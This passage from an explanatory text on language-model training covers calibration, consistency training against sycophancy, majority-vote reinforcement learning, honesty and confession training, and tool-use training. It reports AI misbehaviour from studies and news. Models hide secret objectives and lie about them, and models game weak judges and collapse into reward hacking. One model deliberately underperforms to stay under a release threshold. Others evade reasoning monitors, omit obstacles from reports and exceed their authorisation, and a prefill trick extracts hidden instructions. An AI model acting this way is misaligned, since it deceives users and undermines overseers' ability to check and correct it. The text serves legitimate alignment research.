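|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
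| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR still did best, but its ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, so the model's stated percentages were no longer trustworthy. The model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA. After RLCR training on mathematics, however, the ranking was worse on other subjects, where AUROC was 0.60 compared with 0.67 on mathematics.

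The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that could not all be true. If it gives different dates for the same person's birthday in separate attempts, its confidences in those dates should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA the totals stayed close to that limit, but on unfamiliar question sets they often exceeded it.

When the ranking survives, a developer can correct the percentages, though as with Moon's estimates this takes marked answers from the new subject.

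RLMF transferred better by its own measure. After training only on obscure facts, both 8B models scored above 0.80 on all ten question sets, including mathematics.

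## Training models to answer consistently

RLMF and several other methods treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of confidence. Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers more often. This usually needs no answer key, because the model's own answers serve as the training data, but it can make the model repeat its mistakes more consistently.

### Four kinds of consistency

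- *Across rewordings*: "When was Kalai born?" and "What is Kalai's date of birth?" should get the same date.
- *Across repeated samples*: the same question should get the same answer each time. DeepSeek-V3 failed this test when it gave three birthdays in three attempts.
- *Between producing and judging an answer*: in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.
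- *Between a neutral and a leading prompt*: a model that normally says 2 + 2 is 4 should not switch to 5 because the user says they like that answer. Telling users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*.

Preference training can cause sycophancy. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, human raters tend to prefer agreeable replies, even to factual questions, so the model that predicts their ratings scores those replies higher.

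*Position* (2026) argues that developers should train for such relations between answers directly, instead of specifying the right behaviour for each prompt. Researchers have mostly worked on one kind of consistency at a time, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve another.

### Keeping answers that the model endorses

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, trained a model to agree with its own verdicts:

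1. The model answers a question. For some tasks it also has to write a deliberately wrong answer.
2. The same model judges whether an answer is correct, or picks the better of two options shown in random order.
3. A program keeps only the cases in which the verdict matches what the model was trying to write.
4. The original model trains on both the answers and the verdicts that remain. The newly trained model then produces data for another round.

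The wrong answers and the random order prevent the model from scoring well by approving everything. Across six tasks, the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an early open model, rose from 65% to 94% in three rounds. Chance would give 50%, and training on all the cases without filtering gave 63%.

Accuracy didn't always improve along with consistency. The table compares consistency with the share of correct answers on three of the tasks. In the number puzzles, the model has to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to make the total 52.

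| Task | Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Consistent | 62.9% | 82.6% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| | Correct | 66.8% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| Number puzzles | Consistent | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| | Correct | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Trivia | Consistent | 79.9% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| | Correct | 66.3% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% |

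On the puzzles, the third round erased most of the accuracy gain, while consistency stayed at its peak. On trivia, consistency rose by more than 16 points and accuracy by about one, and unfiltered training did slightly better at 68.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when answering and judging have different strengths, because each can correct the other. A model that doesn't know a fact often can't judge it either.

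### Training on the most coherent set of statements

A model's claims can also contradict each other. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used the model's own grasp of logic to find such conflicts:

1. The model writes some factual claims, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes statements that would follow from it and statements that would contradict it.
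3. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true on its own.
4. A program considers the ways of marking the statements true or false that respect these logical relations, and picks the most probable one.
5. The model trains on the result.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to the seed statement "Kalai was born on 15 June", 40% to "Kalai was born in June" and 80% to "Kalai was born in autumn". These figures are incoherent, since the second statement can't be less likely than the first. If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which scores 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. If the seed is false, the best combination has the second statement false and the third true, which scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. The program therefore marks the seed false, although the model gave it a 60% chance of being true.

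Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known people and things. Their method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% without outside labels. Without the search for a coherent set, accuracy was 77.5%. Training only on seed statements that the model already considered likely gave 80.0%, and results varied by several points between runs, so it isn't clear how much the implications added.

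The method also reduced contradictions. On pairs such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", the untrained model called both true 34.4% of the time, and the trained model 19.2%. Seeds alone reduced the rate nearly as much, to 20.4%.

Training on implications helped more clearly when the seeds were new facts from a trusted source. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered only 2.2% of questions asking for the parent's child. When it was also trained on implications it had generated, it correctly answered 48.3%. The same procedure would teach the model the consequences of a false seed just as effectively.

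### Ignoring the user's hints

Bias-augmented consistency training reduces sycophancy by reusing the model's answer to a neutral prompt. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. In half of the examples it also writes out its reasoning.
2. A program adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. It picks the option at random, so the hint is sometimes right.
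3. The model trains to give its original reply to the version with the hint.

The training data contained only this kind of hint, but Chua and colleagues tested the model against eight other influences. For most of them, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The control model was trained on its own answers to neutral prompts.

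| Influence | Before | Control | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Average of the eight untrained influences | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The model had learned something more general than ignoring one phrase, but it still copied bad arguments. It didn't become more consistent across rewordings either. Chua and colleagues asked 600 questions in ten wordings each and measured the spread of the answers in bits, where 0 means full agreement and 1 means an even split between two answers. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, the same as in the control model.

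### Matching outputs or matching internal states

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared this method with one that trains a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes for each token. They recorded the activations while the model read a neutral prompt, then trained it to produce similar ones when it read the same question with a hint. This training matches activations only for the tokens that both prompts share at the end, and it uses no answers.

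A simple experiment suggested that this could work. When they copied the neutral prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the hinted prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Training had a smaller effect. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer:

| Model | Before | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
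|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on neutral questions changed by at most 2.5 points. The two methods did about equally well on the open models, but in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training to match outputs moved the activations further apart. On Gemini, the strongest and initially least sycophantic model, only training to match outputs made a clear difference, and it was small.

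The target answers also have to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on neutral questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching other parts of the computation in five open models. On one test, matching attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, cut the effect of hints to about 2% of its original size. On another, matching activations, as Irpan and colleagues had done, worked best and cut the effect to 3%. Both methods beat matching outputs on these tests. The best part of the computation to match may therefore depend on the model and the kind of hint.

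All these methods rely on the model's answer to the neutral prompt being good. If a model has learned the misprinted birthday, the training teaches it to keep answering 15 June even when a user correctly objects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that the training can strengthen a model's existing bad behaviour.

A user's remark can also be useful evidence. When Chua and colleagues gave their model tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had started to ignore relevant text. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) claims that models learn to follow hints less without learning which ones deserve attention. To learn that, a model would need examples in which the user is right and the model should change its answer.

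### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Reinforcement learning can reward consistency across repeated samples. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers the same question many times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Developers can therefore train on questions without reference answers, including the test questions themselves.

This works when the majority is right. If 60% of the answers to a mathematics problem are correct, training can push that share towards 100%. But suppose a model answers a question about Kalai's birthday ten times, giving 15 June six times, the right date three times and another date once. The average reward is 0.6, so each answer of 15 June scores 0.4 above average and each right answer 0.6 below it. Training then makes the right answer rarer and the false majority larger in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead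 to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not it is true.

The overall result therefore depends on how often the majority is right at the start. Even so, *TTRL* reports that trained models can become more accurate than their own earlier majority votes, presumably because what they learn from one problem helps with others.

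### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem. They then tested the model on other competitions. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers.

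On the third and largest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply just as the agreement reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees full agreement. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

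A model can collapse in this way without losing its ability to solve problems. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be added to a solution, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, and earned the full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models which had collapsed when trained with majority voting on mathematics did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, probably because the collapse mostly affected their final answers.

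*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared several rewards based on the agreement among a model's answers or its confidence in them. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its correctness, and less on engineering choices. Accuracy did not collapse with small training sets, even when the model initially favoured the wrong answer to every problem.

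*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed into reward hacking with 512 or more. It attributes the collapse to a change that many problems reinforce together, such as a growing tendency to answer 0. Removing this shared change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly argues that the early gains depend on whether the errors in the votes have a shared component. If wrong votes on different problems push the model in different directions, they may largely cancel out.

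### Better votes and outside checks

Several remedies from 2026 make the vote more careful:

- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out.
- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole spread of answers, since a simple vote throws away correct answers in the minority.
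- *Dual Consensus* (2026) samples answers in two stages, so that a false majority in the first doesn't settle the reward.
- TTRL-Guard, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes in a survey of the field, looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold.

The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers. For example, if every sampled answer gives the same wrong birthday, no method of counting the answers will recover the right one.

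Other remedies bring in new evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so that a popular but false answer can lose the vote. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model verified its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. Accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. Sums and programs are also much easier to check than obscure facts, which require a source.

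### What agreement can establish

If a model gives different dates for the same birthday, at most one of them is right. An evaluator can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without knowing the correct date. If the most common date appears in 40% of attempts, at least 60% of the attempts are wrong. Consistent answers don't put a maximum on the error rate, because a model that always answers 15 June could be wrong every time.

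Agreement can still be good evidence of correctness if errors rarely coincide. Two people who each guess a birthday at random will pick the same wrong date only about once in 365 tries. Two answers from one model are not independent in this way, since they come from the same parameters and training text. In Li and colleagues' trivia task, answers the model endorsed were right more often than those it rejected, by about 10%, so agreement was informative but far from proof.

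Training a model for agreement can stop its agreement from being evidence that it is right. Once Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to unrelated questions, its answers agreed perfectly whether or not they were correct. Similarly, a majority reward could make DeepSeek-V3 settle on one of the birthdays it had guessed. By Ren and colleagues' standard, it would then have a belief about the birthday and stating it would be honest, but the date would still have come from a guess. A developer who uses agreement to estimate confidence therefore has to check, after any such training, that agreement still predicts correct answers on questions with a known answer.

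## Training models to report their own misbehaviour

A model that answers consistently can still give a false account of its work. It may withhold the fact that it guessed, cheated on a test or ignored an instruction. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked.

Training could improve self-reports by making the assistant itself more honest, which would involve finding situations in which it would lie and teaching it to tell the truth there. Alternatively, training could create a separate output only for honest reports, where the model never has a reason to lie. Ideally, that output would draw on everything the assistant knows without sharing its tendency to deceive. The reasoning that models write before they answer gives some hope for the separate output, because models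 sometimes state there that they are about to cheat and then hide it in the answer. Hiding it in the reasoning too would usually earn them no extra reward.

### Teaching a model to lie and then admit it

Li and colleagues' method, *self-report fine-tuning*, trains the assistant itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two short conversations for each of 385 high-school-level questions. In one, the model answers correctly and, when the user asks whether the answer was true, says yes. In the other, it gives a wrong answer and says no when asked the same thing. The model was trained on both of its replies in each conversation, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

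The researchers then tested the model on four long tasks in which it had something worse to hide. The prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it booked travel only on American Airlines, whose flights cost far more. In another, it organised a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. In the other two, it posed as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address or pass on a suspicious link.

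When asked afterwards whether it had a secret objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the control cases. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The fine-tuned model still pursued the secret objectives about as often as the original did.

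Admitting the objective also meant disobeying the instruction to conceal it. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the original model followed the developer's instruction over the user's 72% of the time, while the fine-tuned model did so 61% of the time. Some of the confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. All four objectives came from the prompt, and a model that picked up an objective during training might not be able to describe it.

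Training the model to give the false answers was essential. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers already in the conversation, it revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 could already say whether such answers were true about 99% of the time, so this training had almost no dishonesty to correct. Training it to give false answers, without the admissions, lowered its accuracy to 72%, where chance is 50%, and so created errors in its self-reports that training on the admissions could correct.

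The admissions also had to match what the model believed. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call the answer true restored much of it. So if a model learned from a misprint that Kalai's birthday is 15 June, it should be trained to call that date true, because calling it false would mean denying something it believes.

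### The cost in factual errors

The fine-tuned model correctly reported whether its answers were true 96% of the time, but it gave false answers to 39% of new questions like those in its training data, which is too many for it to be used as a product.

In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid the problem by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it already makes. They asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They trained one version on wrong answers that the model had never given, and another on its own wrong answers to the same questions. They tested both versions on SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before this training. The version trained on outside answers got 48% of them wrong, close to the 43% for Li and colleagues' original model. The version trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong, and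 GPT-4.1 without this training got 9% wrong when asked again.

Training on the model's own mistakes also removed most of the benefit. One test prompted the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on outside answers admitted to an error 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as without training. This model also did much worse at revealing secret objectives.

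Chaurasia and colleagues got nearly the same results from mistakes the model made 13% of the time as from mistakes it made 65% of the time. This counts against the explanation that the model believes its own mistakes, so calling them false teaches it to contradict its beliefs. The researchers have no confirmed explanation, and their experiments cover one model, mostly with a single training run.

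A developer could still use the error-prone copy as an auditor without releasing it. Li and colleagues had it answer questions about tasks that the unmodified GPT-4.1 had carried out. It detected secret objectives slightly less often and revealed fewer details than when it had done the work itself, but it did far better than GPT-4.1 did when asked directly. It was also easier to mislead with a cover story planted in the prompt.

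Some models will reveal their instructions without being trained to. When Li and colleagues started Claude Sonnet 4's reply with words such as "My secret objective is", the model completed the sentence with every detail of its instructions. Planting a cover story made this technique much less effective on three of the four tasks, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 resisted the cover story on three.

### Honesty training across five kinds of lie

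In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared many methods on five kinds of dishonesty:

- *Role pressure*: a prompt gives the model a reason to lie, for example by casting it as a campaign worker speaking to a voter.
- *Harmful requests*: the user implies a harmful purpose, and the model, forced to pick an option, picks a wrong answer that it avoids when the same question is neutral.
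- *Password lock*: the model solves mathematics problems properly only if the prompt contains a password.
- *Secret instruction*: the model follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it.
- *Hidden goal*: the model exploits known flaws in the program that rewards it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and denies having such a goal.

The first two settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. The other three used Claude models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave this way. The honesty training used no examples from any of the five settings, because developers most need honesty where they have no correct answers to train on.

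The training examples show a model admitting that it was given harmful instructions. In one, the prompt tells an automotive assistant to play down serious faults, and the assistant assures a driver that grinding brakes are normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant admits that it wasn't. In other examples, the user asks directly about deceptive goals. Fine-tuning on this data raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that described an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%.

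The combined method reached about 80% or more on role pressure, harmful requests and secret instructions. It did worst on hidden goals, where fine-tuning achieved 36% and prompting alone 10%. In that setting, asking the model four times with an honesty prompt was about as likely to produce at least one honest reply as asking once with the best method, but an auditor would still have to work out which reply was true.

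Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate honest output. They tagged certain questions and trained the model to answer them truthfully inside a marked block. To set the block further apart, they gave it an odd style full of text drawings, or trained the ordinary assistant to lie when asked the same questions. None of these versions beat ordinary honesty training. The model still sometimes lied inside the honest block, and training it to be honest there also made its ordinary answers more honest. The best overall result came from a model that had ordinary honesty training and was given the honest-only format in its prompt, without being trained on it.

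However, a model that gives false answers after fine-tuning may not be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* that a lie detector needs testing on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they assert. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might repeat the words by reflex. *Did you lie?* examined seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found only limited evidence that most of them held beliefs contradicting their false answers.

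The same doubt applies to the password-locked model. Wang and colleagues found that it reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its right ones. Part of the rise in measured honesty could therefore come from models losing a trained habit. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code and web text helped much less, and two of the five settings used a model that had not been specially trained to lie.

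Simply asking the models to judge quotations of their own statements separated true from false fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Most of these models had learned to tell a particular lie without learning to defend it in other contexts. A model that defended its lies consistently would be harder to catch.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI has tried the separate output with reinforcement learning. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe the method:

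1. The model carries out a task and receives the usual reward.
2. A system message asks for a *confession*. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met and says whether it met each one. It then lists any uncertainties and judgement calls.
3. A judge model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the task.

A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

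But a model that can fool the judge of its work might also fool the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues respond with the example of a programming task so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. The model gets more reward on average by cheating. If the confession judge accepts a false denial 50% of the time, the model can still do better by pointing to the lines of code that trick the tests, as long as the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time. Admitting to cheating is much easier than solving the problem, and checking one named fault is much easier than searching for every possible fault.

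Training therefore rewards honesty whenever the judge finds a true admission more convincing than a false denial, even if the judge is easy to fool. A true admission is easiest to make convincing when the model cheated deliberately and knows where the evidence is. OpenAI found that its models failed to confess more often when they had misunderstood something than when they had broken a rule on purpose.

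In an experiment by Barak and colleagues, a weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. During training, the model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of its actual length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, missed more and more failures. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model admitted almost every failure.

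They also compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of confession training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because it rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions improved on most of the tests but got worse on one. In that test, the model read that its developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%, and it deliberately answered questions wrongly. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers but not that it had given them to stay below the limit.

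A developer could also look for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning. When Barak and colleagues compared the two, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though reading both sometimes helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which isn't necessarily a fault to confess. Written reasoning can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions, however, also work for models that don't write out their reasoning. The judge doesn't need the correct answers to a task, so OpenAI can add confessions to any reinforcement learning task.

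### Better reports or more honesty

It is disputed whether confession training makes a model more honest. An Anthropic researcher who worked on the honest-only experiments has argued that it may only make the reports more thorough. GPT-5-Thinking, the model OpenAI started with, was already good at confessing before the training. The tests gave it opportunities to misbehave but no particular reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's team examined the mistaken confessions and found no deliberate omissions before or after training. If the original model wasn't hiding anything, the training had no dishonesty to remove. Similarly, Li and colleagues' admissions had no effect on a model that already made them honestly.

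OpenAI's team agrees that outright lies in confessions are rare and that the tests weren't designed to provoke them. They reject the suggestion that the model only learned what its training judge rewards, because a different judge scored the tests and checked for a specific kind of misbehaviour each time. Longer confessions could still have improved the results, since they mention more possible faults. If so, false confessions should also have risen, and they did rise slightly on some tests.

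The team sees stronger evidence in the word-count experiment, where the model learned to deceive the judge without anyone intending it and still learned to admit this. But they didn't train the model on the same task without confessions for comparison. They expect that its confessions would not have improved, while their critic suspects they might have, because a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. Until someone runs that comparison, or tests confessions on a model that starts out lying in them, the results are clearer evidence of better reporting than of greater honesty. Either would help users, but more thorough reporting won't expose a model that knows what it did and wants to hide it.

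The blogger abhishuoza got similar results in a small reproduction, which trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps to write paragraphs with set sentence lengths. A smaller model graded the paragraphs, while a program that counted the words scored the confessions. This made the test easier than OpenAI's, where the confession judge was also weak. The prompt asked for a word count after each sentence, and the model simply copied the required number, so it didn't discover this trick on its own. The model met all the length requirements in 5% of attempts before training and 10% afterwards, so it nearly always had something to confess.

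The confessions became more honest over the 100 steps. This held when a prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against the model's score. When a prompt ordered the model to claim full success regardless of the truth, only about 3% of its confessions were honest. Li and colleagues' model had kept confessing when ordered to conceal, but it had also become less obedient in general.

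abhishuoza also told models without confession training to number every word before they confessed. Most of the false confessions disappeared. At this size, then, the models mainly failed to check their work, and larger ones more often counted the words without being told. In OpenAI's much larger models, the checking may be less of a problem, but this experiment can't say whether the willingness to report is.

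### Deception in current models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it "our most aligned model" (*GPT-6 Astra*). In OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, it never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time. The test measured what the model did, not how it described its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers deception about coding work and a broken search tool.

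On 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what kind of work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The original report didn't identify the evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

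The same model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A persistent model probably also has more misbehaviour to report, since it will try more ways around an obstacle. OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Keeping the base model suggests OpenAI thought further training could fix the problem.

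OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so developers have more need for the model itself to report honestly.

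A lie detector might miss such an omission because, as Anthropic notes, it scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. OpenAI also asks models to report uncertainties and unmet objectives in their confessions, which could reveal such omissions if the model includes the relevant objective in its list of objectives.

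## Training models to call tools

When a model reports on its work, it often has to describe its tool calls, such as the searches it ran or the code it executed. It also has to be trained to make those calls, which means learning which tool suits a task, when to call it, what arguments (inputs such as a search phrase) to supply, and how to use the result. Early methods taught this mostly through examples. Newer methods let the model try calls during reinforcement learning and reward it for a correct final answer.

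### Keeping calls that make text easier to predict

Ordinary web pages don't show where a writer used a calculator, so examples of tool calls are scarce. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model create its own. They used GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. For each tool, the procedure was:

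1. The model reads a few handwritten examples of calls, followed by a passage from the web.
2. It proposes calls at points in the passage where it gives a high probability to starting one.
3. A program runs the proposed calls.
4. A filter keeps a call only if the result makes the next few words easier to predict.
5. The model trains on the original passages with the remaining calls and their results inserted.

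The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

- *L⁺* is the model's loss on the next tokens when it sees the call and its result. The loss is a weighted sum of −log(probability) over five tokens, with weights falling from 1/3 for the first to 1/15 for the fifth.
- *L⁻* is the smaller of two losses: the loss with no call, and the loss with the call but without its result.
- *τ* (tau) is the minimum improvement, which Schick and colleagues set separately for each tool.

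L⁻ includes the call without its result because the call alone can help predict the next tokens. For example, the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?" already suggests that a length comes next. With natural logarithms, τ = 1 means the result must make the next tokens about 2.7 times as probable on average.

In a sentence about the Nile, a tool call asking for the river's length lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical text, a call dividing 85 patients by 23% gave a meaningless number and raised the loss by 0.02, so the filter removed it. But the filter isn't a perfect test of usefulness, because a search for "Fast train success" lowered the loss by 0.92 even though it returned an irrelevant article about a song. The method also needs a lot of text, since more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

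The table shows the share of correct answers with calls turned off and on, compared with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Test | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer, calls on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (T-REx) | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

The gain on trivia questions was small, which Schick and colleagues attribute to a simple search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a failed search. The model also couldn't use one tool's result in a call to another, because its training examples contained only independent calls.

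Toolformer learned, to some extent, when to call a tool. On T-REx, it made a call for 40.3% of statements and got 44.3% of the rest right, compared with 34.9% across all statements without tools. It was therefore skipping calls where its memory was more reliable. For the results in the table, however, the software started a call whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. This raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%, but it also raised the call rate to 98.1%. The filter did not account for the computation each call requires.

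### Imitating recorded calls

WebGPT (Nakano et al., OpenAI, 2021) learned to browse the web from human demonstrations. It could refine a search and look through several results, but training it required a lot of human work. A stronger model can supply the demonstrations instead. In *MaskSearch* (2025), a model learns to fill gaps in a text by imitating the reasoning and searches of a more advanced system.

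Training on examples works well for teaching a model the form of a tool call. Without it, a model may misspell an argument, leave one out or add one that the tool doesn't accept. In *Factored Agents*, Roth, Hidey and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 11,241 training examples for 30 airline and retail tools. They fine-tuned small models to write the calls, while GPT-4o planned each step in plain language. On simulated customer service tasks, adding a 4-billion-parameter model raised the success rate from 37% to 45% in retail but lowered it from 29% to 25% for airlines. A 12-billion-parameter model improved both, to 42% in retail and 31% for airlines. Learning the tools also made a 7-billion-parameter model worse at school mathematics.

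Examples are less suited to teaching a model when to call a tool. A recorded search shows what the demonstrator needed to look up, which may not be what the trained model needs. The same problem arises when developers reuse one model's refusal labels to train another.

### Rewarding the final answer

Through reinforcement learning, a model can learn which tool calls help. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search while they reason. As with any other tool call, the program pauses the model and inserts the results, in this case the top three passages. The model can then answer or search again, up to a step limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

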